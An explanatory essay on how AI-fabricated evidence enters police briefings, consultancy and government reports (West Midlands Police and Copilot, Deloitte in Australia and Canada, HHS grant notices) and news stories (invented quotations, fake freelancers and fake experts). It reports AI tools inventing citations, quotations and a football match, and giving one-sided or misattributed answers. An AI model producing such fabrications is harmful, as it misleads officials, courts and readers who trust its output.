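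The errors support the finding. All seven false claims about Amsterdam made the disorder look worse than it was or blamed the Maccabi fans for too much of it. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven going in that direction would be 1 in 128. That figure overstates the evidence because the errors were not independent. Several may have come from the same phone call or Copilot query, and an officer who asks a chatbot for examples of bad behaviour by a club's fans will get a one-sided answer. Still, the officers used the claim about the river even though they had official Dutch reports that contradicted it.

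This kind of bias explains why an institution adopts a claim, whether a person or an AI produced it. A police force that accepts whatever fits its expectations is as likely to approve a false claim as a true one, so its approval is no evidence that a claim is true (a likelihood ratio of 1). Bias explains the adoption of the West Ham match claim less well, since that claim hardly supported the case for a ban. Haste or carelessness is enough to explain that error.

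The motive is disputed. When one MP asked Lord Mann whether the facts had changed slightly to fit the decision, Mann said they had. The committee's chair suggested that officers had searched for a reason to justify the ban. O'Hara denied this, arguing that the search took place while the force was still planning to receive the fans. He may well be right about West Ham, but his point does not cover the claims in the gold commander's letter of 10 October, written after the group's chair had asked for a clearer rationale.

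Officers also had apparent corroboration. Guildford told MPs that the national football policing unit had reviewed the force's decision and supported it. Mark Roberts, the chief constable who leads on football policing nationally, had received Lord Mann's report on Amsterdam but left it out of the risk assessment because he thought West Midlands' direct conversation with the Dutch had superseded it. Because he treated that conversation as the better evidence, the review could not independently support the force's account of it.

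Roberts argued that the account had independent support because everyone agreed that fans had pulled down a flag and that there had been appalling chanting and a disturbance involving a taxi. But this agreement supports the milder version of events, since one damaged taxi does not corroborate serious assaults on several drivers.

### The denials

The errors spread beyond the advisory group. An officer told Cooke's team that the force had drawn its main media messages from the silver commander's report. In interviews, police representatives presented the fans' behaviour as the basis for the ban and did not mention the wider risk of protests or the threats to the fans. Cooke put this down to carelessness. On 21 November, O'Hara wrote to the Home Affairs Committee that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities.

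That weekend, The Sunday Times exposed the problem by asking the Dutch police about the leaked October report, a check the British police had not made. The Dutch police did not recognise parts of the account. The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, had also obtained official Dutch reports that contradicted the British force. On 24 November the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2025), wrote to Guildford to ask about "the provenance of the intelligence gathered" and how confident he was in it.

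Guildford appeared before the committee a week later. He admitted that the reference to the West Ham match was wrong and attributed it to "social media scraping". When Paul Kohler, an MP, suggested that the force had put the result of an AI search straight into the report, Guildford replied, "Not at all." On 6 January he told MPs instead that an officer had "basically googled" the fixture, and said, "We do not use AI." When the chair asked whether he meant Google's AI function, he said he had been told it was just a Google search. O'Hara also denied that anyone had used AI.

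Someone else at the force had told Cooke's inspectors that the match came from Copilot. On 12 January, Guildford wrote to the committee to correct his evidence and apologise. He said he had learned of Copilot's role while the force was responding to the inspectors.

The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it. Staff had used Copilot without authorisation and had not initially told him or O'Hara. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised Guildford's "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since MPs had asked him specifically about AI five weeks earlier. His denial had the same weakness as the October report, because he was repeating assurances from colleagues, none of whom had run the search.

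Guildford also stood by the claims about Amsterdam, because he trusted the chief inspector who had spoken to the Dutch. Citing the Dutch commanders, he told MPs that fans had attacked taxi drivers and that people had been thrown into the river. When the commanders contradicted this, he suspected that they were under local pressure. According to the committee, however, senior officers had repeated some of the Copilot material in their evidence. The exchange it cites covers the 500 to 600 fans, the links to the Israeli army, the river and the taxi drivers. If even one of those claims came from Copilot, the police had told Parliament that a chatbot's claim came from Dutch police commanders, which made it look better supported than it was.

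### A simpler story

When Cooke published his letter, he was already warning that some media reports were conflating parts of the evidence. On the same day, the MP Caroline Dinenage told the House of Commons that a "hallucinated AI report" about a fictitious match was one reason for the decision, according to Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026). The Independent's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban may have been politically influenced, say MPs* also treated the hallucination as having helped the police's case.

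Harris (2026) covered the committee's discovery of further Copilot claims, which gave its headline, *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*, better grounds. The headline still overstates the committee's findings. MPs found AI-derived claims in the force's documents, but did not find that those claims had led the police to seek a ban.

The police watchdog has made the same mistake about dates. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) stated in August 2026 that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans", although the group had given its advice on 16 October. The wording is defensible if it refers to the decision to keep the ban, since the group was supposed to consider the matter afresh on the 24th, but most readers will take it to mean that the briefing came before the ban.

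Each of these versions is only slightly wrong, and a single invented match is much easier to explain than a month of meetings and letters. But the inaccuracy affects what people should do. If the AI error had caused the ban, keeping Copilot out of police work might have prevented it. The inquiries blame weak checking and a one-sided view of the evidence, which would remain without Copilot.

### The official response

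The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had no confidence in Guildford, and he retired in January 2026. She also told the Commons that she would return to police use of AI in a planned White Paper on police reform. In March, Police Oracle's *Police chief 'absolutely determined' to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reported that the force had not yet lifted a temporary suspension of Copilot.

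None of the Home Affairs Committee's formal recommendations concerns AI. The committee asked the force to promote transparency and attention to detail, and asked the government to consider how safety advisory groups could challenge evidence better. The government replied in April, in a document published as the committee's *4th Special Report* (2026). The government is reviewing the guidance for these groups, partly to help them challenge evidence better, but declined for now to create a formal way to escalate controversial cases.

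The IOPC opened an investigation on 19 January, and the force referred a senior officer and a staff member to it over the use of AI. By August, investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and had told five people that they were under investigation. Guildford, the staff member and a senior officer who helped compile the briefing face possible findings of gross misconduct. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. Guildford may have failed to ensure that the document received enough scrutiny. Two other senior officers are under investigation for less serious misconduct. The IOPC has yet to decide whether anyone has a case to answer.

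### AI as the analyst

In Birmingham, people wrote the assessment, and someone used AI to look up a fact for it. A more ambitious use of AI is to have it do the analysis.

Intelligence analysts use structured analytical techniques to limit their own biases. In one, analysis of competing hypotheses, they list several explanations and look for evidence against each. West Midlands Police could have compared the idea that Maccabi fans caused most of the violence in Amsterdam with the idea that both sides did. The fan in the canal would have counted against the first idea. A broken taxi window would have fitted both, so it would not have helped the police choose between them.

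These techniques are slow because trained people must work through them as a group. *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Dimyanoglu, 2026) describes an attempt to replace the group with a team of AI agents, and concludes that AI apparently cannot do intelligence analysis. This was one person's weekend project, so it is weak evidence about what a government agency could build with more time and better models.

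Agents that run on the same model will often make the same mistakes, so they may not catch one another's errors as a group of people would. A structured technique also doesn't establish that the evidence is real. If an agent invents a witness and adds her to the table of evidence, the conclusion will be unfounded even if every later step is done correctly. The finished table may even make the conclusion more persuasive, as the regression output did in the school reading example.

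According to an article in Small Wars Journal (2026), former US intelligence official Anthony Vinci believes that American agencies are incorporating AI into every stage of their work, from collection and processing to analysis and distribution. His assessment is not an official account, and it does not cover how much of any finished report an AI system wrote.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal that does not represent the agency's position, recommends using AI for "asset validation", which means testing whether an informant is genuine. It also predicts that AI will fill the information environment with disinformation and noise. If the validation software relies on public information, fabricated reports could make an informant's false story look well supported.

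The risk is smaller when the system compares documents that the agency already holds. A program that compared Curveball's statements with his travel records might have found the conflict years earlier. West Midlands Police could have asked an AI system to list every disagreement between its draft and the official Dutch reports. An officer could then have checked each one against the reports, including who had ended up in the canal.

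## How fabricated evidence enters government and consultancy reports

More people usually work on an official report than worked on the Birmingham police briefing. A department commissions the report, and its staff or a contractor drafts it. The writers' managers review the draft, the department comments on it, and a senior person approves it before the department publishes it. Any of these people could look up the references, but doing so may not be anyone's specific job.

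The Australian government has released many of the emails behind one such report under freedom of information law, so readers can see what each person checked.

### Deloitte's welfare review

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, such as pausing their payments. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

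With DEWR's consent, Deloitte's staff used a ChatGPT-based tool to help analyse the system's computer code. Just before delivery, they also used chatbots to prepare the text for publication, without telling DEWR. In a letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) explained that the team had asked the chatbots to shorten a summary of a court case. The team had also given the chatbots the source list and draft citations, and asked them to complete the citations according to a style guide.

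Completing a citation is riskier than formatting one, because a language model can invent a year or page number where one is missing.

Deloitte's staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. DEWR could comment in the final week. On 1 July, one of its officials sent Deloitte a timetable, which DEWR (2025) later released. DEWR would send its comments by Wednesday, Deloitte would fix the formatting and remove the "draft" watermark on Thursday, and the final report would arrive on Friday. The official also listed nine broken links and three problems with page numbers, mostly in the footnotes. Somebody at DEWR had evidently clicked on the links, but they could not have detected an invented book that way, because its footnote had no link.

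Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, caught it instead. Deloitte had repeatedly cited a book on Australia's welfare agency by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Crawford confirmed that she had never written it. On 22 August, seven weeks after delivery, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked DEWR and Deloitte about this book and three other suspicious works. (The public had less time to spot the errors. The newspaper dates publication to July, but the Senate was apparently still demanding the report's release around the start of August.)

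Five days later, the journalist raised a more serious problem. Deloitte had attributed a quote to a Federal Court judge, whose name it misspelled, and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that contains neither paragraph. It had also given the case the citation of an unrelated migration case.

DEWR then checked the references one by one. The checker marked dozens for review, though many of the faults were trivial, such as a wrong year or an outdated link. It could not find some works at all. It marked one footnote accurate, presumably because the cited page existed, but the footnote's web address ended in "dewr.gov.au+2", repeated several times. This looks like the labels that ChatGPT attaches to its sources, which suggests that someone had used a chatbot to search for sources as well as to tidy them.

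### Explanations and corrections

On the day of the first inquiry, Deloitte drafted a press statement saying that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". In a 2 September letter to the finance department, Deloitte confirmed that AI tools had caused errors and said it had told DEWR this. Rishniw (2025), the deputy secretary at DEWR, replied that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was the cause. She asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 percent of the fee.

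DEWR published a corrected version on 3 October. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reported more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes, and a rewritten reference list. On the report's web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), DEWR called these changes "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes".

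The new version also disclosed the use of AI in the code analysis, which DEWR had approved. In its letter about the changes, Deloitte did not mention disclosing the use of chatbots on the citations. Rudge took the new passage as a confession that AI had done the "core analysis" and concluded that nobody could trust the recommendations. The errors Deloitte admitted in its confidential letter came from preparing the text for publication, which points to a narrower fault. The code analysis may also contain AI errors, but the citation errors are not evidence that it does.

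In October, Deloitte's Australian chief executive apologised and acknowledged in a letter that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes (Deloitte, 2025). By December the partner responsible was leaving the firm, according to an Australian Financial Review story reproduced by amediadragon (2025), and the finance department was checking the quality of Deloitte's work for other departments. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that the department was also reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier. DEWR replaced the report again in February 2026 "to address identified corrections", so the first round of corrections, which Deloitte's chief risk officer had overseen, was apparently incomplete.

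### Decorative and load-bearing references

Deloitte maintained from the first day that the errors did not affect its findings. A DEWR spokesman said the substance of the review and all its recommendations remained. Institutions often defend themselves this way, sometimes correctly.

A claim that cites a false reference may still have enough support from other evidence, or it may depend on that reference. A reader can find out by removing the reference and seeing what evidence is left.

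Deloitte's main findings pass this test fairly well. The firm was examining an IT system, and its footnotes cite interview records and internal documents as well as published work. Citing an invented law book does not affect whether the software had defects. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had also found in a separate report that hundreds of payment suspensions were unlawful.

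The defence is weaker for the legal and comparative parts of the report. Deloitte had cited Crawford's nonexistent book in six footnotes, each with specific page numbers, such as 47–9 or 122–5. On the evening of the first inquiry, it sent DEWR a list of corrections that replaced all six citations with the same real book chapter, which Crawford wrote with two others, and gave no page numbers. Writers who had taken six different points from that chapter should have been able to say where each one was. More likely, someone had looked for a real work that resembled the invented one.

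Deloitte had also cited an invented article by Carolyn Adams about choice and responsibility in social security. It proposed to replace this with a real article by Adams on a different subject, the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office, and added a second work by other authors. According to *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*, Rudge said that in the published corrections Deloitte had replaced single fake references with as many as eight real ones. He inferred that the original claims had not come from any particular source.

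One recommendation cited a real article by Terry Carney, a welfare law scholar, under an invented title. Deloitte used it to support building the IT system from separate modules, but the journalist pointed out that Carney argues in it against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that modules would allow more human judgment in complex cases, so its recommendation did not conflict with Carney's position. That may be a good argument for modules, but it is Deloitte's own, and citing Carney adds no support to the recommendation.

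The invented quotation is harder to dismiss because it stated a legal rule about who must prove that a welfare recipient owes a debt. In legal writing, a judge's words are often the evidence that a rule exists. Other authorities may support the same rule, but Deloitte would have had to cite them. The quotation was also in the body of the report, so Deloitte was wrong to tell DEWR on 22 August that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only".

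If Deloitte could delete a dozen references without weakening its conclusions, those references had never supported the conclusions, and the report gave readers a false impression of how much scholarship did. An unchanged recommendation also does not prove that anyone reconsidered it. Deloitte assured DEWR that the findings were unaffected on the same day it learned of the problem, before it knew about the invented quotation.

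By then, the welfare charity ACOSS had already told the government that the Deloitte report "clearly demonstrates that there are flaws across this entire system". ACOSS was also relying on the Ombudsman's report from the previous week.

Brookes's news story, *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*, relied more heavily on Deloitte. It reported Deloitte's finding that New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden all depend much less on automation. DEWR's checker later found the sources Deloitte had listed for the first three countries, but could not find the only listed article with Sweden in its title. The finding about Sweden may still be true, but readers of the news story had no way to know that it had less support than the others, and were unlikely to see a correction to a footnote on page 94.

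### The teen pregnancy ruling

A US court has considered a policy that cited apparently nonexistent studies where the law required evidence. Since 2010, Congress has funded local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. The law reserves three-quarters of the grant money for repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation" and the rest for developing and testing new ones.

On 23 June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications on new terms. Every programme would have to teach abstinence and promote "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how a healthy body works. Three days later, HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants. Two counties and two nonprofit groups sued.

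HHS cited seven articles in its notices to applicants. Kate Talmor, in a declaration for the plaintiffs, reported that five of them could not be found as cited. Two seemed to be made up, and the other three resembled articles in different journals. Judge Christopher Cooper wrote in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that some of the studies appeared not to exist or not to support what HHS had cited them for, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". HHS did not admit to using AI, so its use of AI remains an inference.

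On 19 August, Cooper blocked the new policy while the case continues. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, requires them to act reasonably and explain their reasons. Cooper held that the policy was "likely arbitrary and capricious", meaning that HHS had probably not met this requirement.

Cooper considered the body literacy requirement separately for the two kinds of grant. Most of the money had to go to repeating proven programmes, but according to the uncontested evidence, no existing programme centred on body literacy and met the other new conditions. HHS had written of a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". Cooper therefore thought the requirement seemed incompatible with the statute, though he did not need to decide that. The smaller fund allowed untested ideas, but HHS had not explained why every recipient should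 test this one when it had previously funded many others.

The ruling is preliminary. Cooper did not have the full record of how HHS had made its decision, and the government's lawyers hardly defended the substance of the policy, arguing that they could not discuss it fully at such short notice. They focused on whether the court could hear the case. Education Week (2026) reported that they called the case "a premature attack" on grant decisions that HHS had not yet made.

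The suspicious citations were also a small part of the case, taking up a few lines of Cooper's 61-page opinion. He also found that HHS had not defined what it was forbidding, had ignored evidence that teaching only abstinence does not generally work, and had not acknowledged how much it was changing the programme. He would very probably have reached the same decision even if all seven articles had been genuine, since articles about body literacy would not by themselves show that teaching it prevents pregnancies.

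Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) therefore overstates the judge's finding when it says that HHS had "built" its policy on nonexistent citations. More usefully, it observes that the false citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none was available.

The evidence suggests that HHS had settled on the policy before it looked for support. A government lawyer told the court that the notices "reflect the administration's priorities". HHS had also issued similar restrictions in July 2025, and another judge had struck them down, partly because HHS had not explained them. The articles therefore probably had little influence on the decision. But the law required HHS to justify it, and HHS had little other evidence on body literacy. A reference that didn't influence the writer's conclusion can still be essential to a reader who wants to know whether that conclusion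 is justified.

DEWR let Deloitte replace an invented book with a real chapter and keep its recommendations, but US courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time. HHS's lawyers therefore could not justify the policy by finding better articles or softening its terms at the hearing. Cooper rejected their suggestion that some programmes would not have to cover abstinence or body literacy, because HHS had written that all of them would.

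The ruling did not restore the cancelled grants, because Cooper was unsure whether a different court should decide that question. Readers could easily conclude the opposite from HealthDay's headline, *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026).

### Other reports

HealthDay noted that federal health policy had relied on suspected AI-generated citations before. The best-known example is the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. A commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published it in May 2025. A week later, the Washington news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited sources did not exist. The Washington Post then found that some of the cited web addresses contained "oaicite", a marker associated with OpenAI's tools. The marker is stronger evidence of AI use than a nonexistent source, because even a careless person would have no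 reason to type it, but it does not show whether AI also wrote any of the argument. The White House blamed formatting problems, and HHS said the substance of the report was unchanged.

A second Deloitte case arose in Canada, where the province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid the firm almost C$1.6 million for a plan to address shortages of health workers. In November 2025, The Independent, a local news site unrelated to the British newspaper, found at least four false citations in the plan. Some credited real researchers with papers they had not written. Deloitte said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations but not to write the report, and that it stood by the recommendations.

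| Report | What was false | AI use | Who exposed it | Time until exposure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | Books, articles and a judge's words | Admitted | An academic and a newspaper | 7 weeks after delivery | Two corrected versions, partial refund |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | At least four citations | Admitted for some citations | A local news site | About 6 months | Deloitte stood by its recommendations |
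| "Make America Healthy Again" | At least seven sources | Inferred from traces in links | A news site | 1 week | Corrected version |
| HHS teen pregnancy notices | Apparently five of seven articles | Inferred | Plaintiffs in a lawsuit | About 3 weeks | Court blocked the policy for now |

The Canadian plan's conclusions are more likely to have depended on its invented references than most of the Australian report's were. Some of the invented papers supported statements about whether measures to recruit and keep health workers were worth their cost. A government needs that evidence to decide how much to spend on such measures, and can't get it by inspecting a computer system. The recommendations may still be sensible, but Deloitte would need to show that other evidence supports the estimates.

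South Africa withdrew an AI policy and KPMG withdrew a report on agentic AI because of false references. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has also had to answer for false references in its reports. Withdrawing a document is more cautious than replacing its footnotes because it gives the writers time to check which conclusions need new evidence, but it can be excessive if only a few references are wrong and no conclusion depends on them. A withdrawn report may still remain in other people's files and bibliographies.

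### Evidence from outside government

False evidence can also reach government from members of the public. Parliamentary committees invite written submissions, publish many of them and draw on them in their own reports. A committee member may reasonably assume that a professor has checked their own submission, and a later writer can cite it as evidence given to Parliament.

In 2023, a group of Australian accounting academics apologised for a submission to a Senate inquiry into consultancy firms. One of them had used Google's Bard chatbot, which invented scandals involving some of the largest firms. The submission falsely claimed that KPMG was involved in a wage theft case and that the liquidators of a construction company were suing Deloitte. The firms knew that the accusations were false and complained. Nobody has the same reason to complain about an invented article that supports a submission's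 argument, especially if its supposed author doesn't exist.

A department can require a contractor to check references or disclose its use of AI as a condition of payment, but a committee has no contract with the people who send it submissions. Its staff have to check each submission themselves or publish it unchecked.

### The cases nobody found

In all four cases in the table, someone outside the publishing institution exposed the false references. Australia's finance department told senators it had learned of Deloitte's errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*.

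Exposure also depended on luck. Rudge worked at the same university as the supposed author of the invented book, and the people suing HHS had a strong motive to look up every article. A routine report on a dull subject may never have a reader with such a connection or motive, so its false references could go unnoticed for years. Unsupported citations are probably underrepresented among the known cases because they are harder to catch than invented works.

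The list of scandals therefore can't show how often government reports contain fabricated evidence, or whether consultants are worse than civil servants. To estimate the true rate, someone would have to look up every reference in a random sample of reports, which would take a lot of work. DEWR's staff had to go through more than 140 numbered footnotes in the final report alone, and for most of them their spreadsheet records only whether the work existed and the details were right. Checking whether each work supported the sentence that cited it would have taken much longer.

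## How newsrooms pass on AI-generated claims

Journalists exposed the false references in both Deloitte reports and in the "Make America Healthy Again" report, but newsrooms publish AI errors too. A false claim can come from a reporter's own research, a freelance writer, a company that sells ready-made articles, a publicist or an official document. At a daily paper, usually only the reporter checks a quotation against its source, and editors rely on that check.

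### Quotations from a reporter's own research

On 14 April 2026, the New York Times published a story about Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, securing a parliamentary majority. Its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, quoted the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling members who had left his party "turncoats" who should resign that night, but he never said this.

As Cyca (2026) explains in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, Stevis-Gridneff had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool gave her links to a video of a speech, along with a summary of his comments that looked like quotations transcribed from it. She could have caught the error by watching the video. The Times requires editors to review anything that staff produce with AI, but an editor reading the finished story would have seen what looked like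 an ordinary political quotation.

The day after publication, a reader who could not find the quotation in Poilievre's March speeches asked Stevis-Gridneff on the social network Bluesky where it came from. The Times did not correct the story until 1 May, and explained that the reporter was not a regular Bluesky user. The false quotation had Poilievre demanding the immediate resignation of members who switched parties. In the genuine quotation that replaced it, he proposed letting constituents petition to remove them.

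The technology site Ars Technica had retracted a story for a similar reason in February. Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, was working from bed with a fever and tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from his source material. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of the engineer Scott Shambaugh's words, which he published as quotations. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said them.

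The Dutch newspaper NRC found that 15 of the 53 newsletter posts by its former editor Peter Vandermeersch contained quotations that did not appear in the publications he had cited. Vandermeersch, also a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis in Ireland, explains in The Irish Times' *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026) that he had summarised reports with AI tools and worked from the summaries. He says he should have presented the words as paraphrases.

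Vandermeersch attributed quotations to eight people from a journalism project, but none of the quotations appeared anywhere in it. One of the eight writes in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that there was nothing to paraphrase, because she could not find any occasion on which she had expressed the idea. Removing the quotation marks and adding "he suggested" would have fixed some of these errors but left others just as false.

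AI research tools can also hide a claim's origin even when the claim is accurate. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* summarises a test by Velora, a company that makes an AI research agent. Velora found that research tools, including its own, sometimes retrieved a correct fact but cited a blog or content farm instead of the primary source. This happened in 5 percent of briefs from the best product and nearly half of those from the worst. A reporter who follows such a link will find the claim there and may not look for the primary source.

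### A freelance writer nobody had met

In May 2025, Wired published a feature about couples who marry inside online games such as Minecraft, by a writer using the name Margaux Blanchard. Wired removed it two weeks later because the people in it did not seem to exist. In *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, a story for the British trade publication Press Gazette, Tobitt (2025) found that at least six publications had run work under that name.

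A fact-check and a second edit by someone more senior might have caught the story. Wired's first-time contributors should generally get both, but its managers admitted that this story had received no senior edit and no proper fact-check, as Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. The managers did not explain why. The writer had answered the editor's notes promptly and pleasantly, so nothing seemed wrong until the writer could not provide the details that Wired's payment system required. An editor then ran the story through two AI detectors, and both classified it as probably human-written.

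In 2026, the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, discovered that it had published an AI-written column by a fake author, according to *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026). It found out because the name on the invoice did not match the name on the column. The payment system required proof of the writer's identity, which the editing process had not.

Other editors rejected Blanchard after asking about her sources. One gave her a hypothetical example of someone she might interview, and she replied that she would speak to that person. Jacob Furedi, editor of the magazine Dispatch, looked for the Colorado town she proposed to visit and found that it did not exist.

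Nobody has publicly identified Blanchard, so the AI use is an inference, though the editors at Wired had good grounds for it. The case appears to be part of a larger operation. Business Insider first removed two of her essays and later took down about 40 by various supposed authors, according to Techdirt's *Business Insider Pulls 40+ Essays After Getting Conned By AI-Using Scammers*.

### The summer reading list

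Also in May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a supplement called "Heat Index" with a summer reading list. The list named real authors, but more than half of the books did not exist, including *Tidewater*, attributed to Isabel Allende.

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had used AI to make the list for King Features and had not checked it. King Features, which is owned by the publisher Hearst, sells comics, columns and supplements to newspapers. Nobody at the Sun-Times reviewed the supplement. A spokesman for the paper's owner told 404 Media that the paper did not usually review inserts from King Features (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). The material came from a newspaper publisher, so staff assumed that editors there had already checked it.

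Readers had even less chance of knowing this. According to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025), newspapers usually label bought-in material, but the cover of this supplement carried only the Sun-Times's name. The list also had no byline. A reader would naturally have assumed that the paper's staff had chosen the books, but nobody on the staff had read the list.

### Experts supplied by publicists

Reporters who need a comment from a psychologist or a gardener often post a request on a service such as Qwoted, and publicists reply with quotations. A company that supplies an expert may get its name in the story and a link that helps it rank higher in search results. It can get the same benefits by inventing an expert, without having to pay a real one.

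Dr Eleni Nicolaou, supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared more than 30 times in recent months in outlets such as Forbes, Vice and Glamour. In *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, Waugh (2026) found no trace of her practice. Her social media profiles all led back to Davincified, a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits and lists her as its expert in residence. Qwoted removed her after her details turned out to be false.

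Waugh's headline is worded more confidently than the investigation itself. Waugh reports that analysis "suggests" AI produced the woman's photograph and much of her output, and that nobody could verify that she exists.

Qwoted, the reporters and their editors could each have asked for proof of her qualifications. A quick search would not have been enough, because the website, profiles and articles it turned up would all have come from the same source or relied on it. Each article that quoted her also made her look more credible to the next outlet.

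Newsrooms can pass on fake expert comments on a large scale. Press Gazette has a dossier of more than 500 stories in major news outlets based on press releases from one company, MyJobQuote, that contained fake or misleading comments. MyJobQuote and two related companies had supplied more than 20 fake experts. *Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026) examined 250 articles that quoted experts in five British newspapers and found more people who were probably invented. Waugh and Ponsford chose those newspapers because they had printed such material before, so the result does not show how common the problem is elsewhere.

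### Official documents and "according to"

A reporter who attributes a claim with "according to the report" can be accurate even if the report is wrong, because the reporter is only describing what it contains. Attribution lets an outlet publish a claim quickly without investigating it, and it records where the claim came from. But readers may reasonably think that editors would not publish a claim they did not believe.

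The Australian news story that repeated Deloitte's poorly supported finding about Sweden attributed it accurately. To discover the problem, the journalist would have had to look up Deloitte's sources, and reporters covering a long official report rarely have time for that. Many press accounts of the Birmingham fan ban likewise relied on what the police had said about Amsterdam.

Some outlets accept responsibility for such errors. Cyca recalls editing a story for The Narwhal, a Canadian magazine, that gave the wrong size for a protected area in Nunavut. The magazine published a correction even though the number came from the official press release, apparently without the use of AI.

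AI can also write the statements that officials give to reporters. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) describes a Californian newspaper story about a grant for planting trees and shade on school campuses. An AI detector classified the story as human-written but flagged a quotation in it as AI-generated. The reporter probably received the quotation already written. This differs from the Poilievre case. If a school official read and approved the statement, it is the official's statement even if AI drafted it, and the reporter quoted it correctly. The reporter still has to check any factual claims in it.

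### One item, many copies

Through syndication, Buscaglia's list became two newspapers' recommendations. Similarly, some of Vandermeersch's newsletter posts also ran as articles in the Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph, according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026).

Rewriting a story removes the identical wording that lets an attentive reader recognise a reprint. The American newspaper company McClatchy has an AI tool that turns its reporters' stories into new versions for different audiences. In April 2026, the Sacramento Bee used it on a story about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, then a congressman, and one sentence in the new version mixed up the experiences of different women. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that the journalists who worked on the original story reviewed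 the new version and missed the mistake. The Bee then removed the sentence without publishing a correction. A McClatchy executive said an editor had found it unclear which witness the sentence referred to.

AI can make rival newspapers appear to agree. Alex Preston, a freelance critic, admitted using AI to write parts of a book review that the New York Times published in February 2026. The AI-generated text included material plagiarised from an earlier Guardian review of the same book. Someone who read both could have thought that two critics had independently reached similar judgments.

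Mashable and Fast Company both followed up on Blanchard's Wired feature, which Mashable called "charming". Passing on a story because Wired published it differs somewhat from citing Wired to confirm a claim already in doubt. Blanchard came closer to the second when she showed editors her earlier bylines as proof that she was a real journalist. One editor who had turned her down admitted that he might have believed her if he had seen them.

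None of these cases involves an official body citing an AI-fabricated news story as confirmation, as the auditors did in the bridge example. That step is plausible but not well documented. It would be easy to miss, since editors who retract a story seldom look for everyone who relied on it.

### Sites that imitate newsrooms

News-USA Today, a website unconnected with the newspaper USA Today, appears to lack the editors, the reputation to protect and the means of correcting mistakes that organisations in the earlier cases have. In two months of 2026 it quoted at least five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The EFF's Josh Richman, whose account Techdirt republished, got no answer from the site's listed contacts. After the EFF tried to reach them, News-USA Today published another story, which quoted an invented executive director.

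The EFF does not know whether AI wrote the quotations. There is no sign that the site has an editor who could have caught them. The site gains credibility by using the names of the EFF and, more loosely, USA Today. Advertising helps fund such sites. A NewsGuard investigation cited by EU DisinfoLab found adverts from Disney, Adobe and Amazon beside fabricated stories on AI content farms.

Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that most stories on Quartz, an established business news site, now come from one reporter who appears to use AI heavily and publishes more than 50 a day. In an eight-hour day, that would leave less than ten minutes per story, which is too little time for anyone to check each one very thoroughly, though the stories may still be correct.

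### How much news AI writes

The best measurement of AI use in American newspapers is from summer 2025. Russell and colleagues ran 186,507 online articles from 1,528 newspapers through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It classified 5.2 percent as AI-generated and another 4 percent as part human and part AI writing. The rate was 9.3 percent at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 percent at larger ones.

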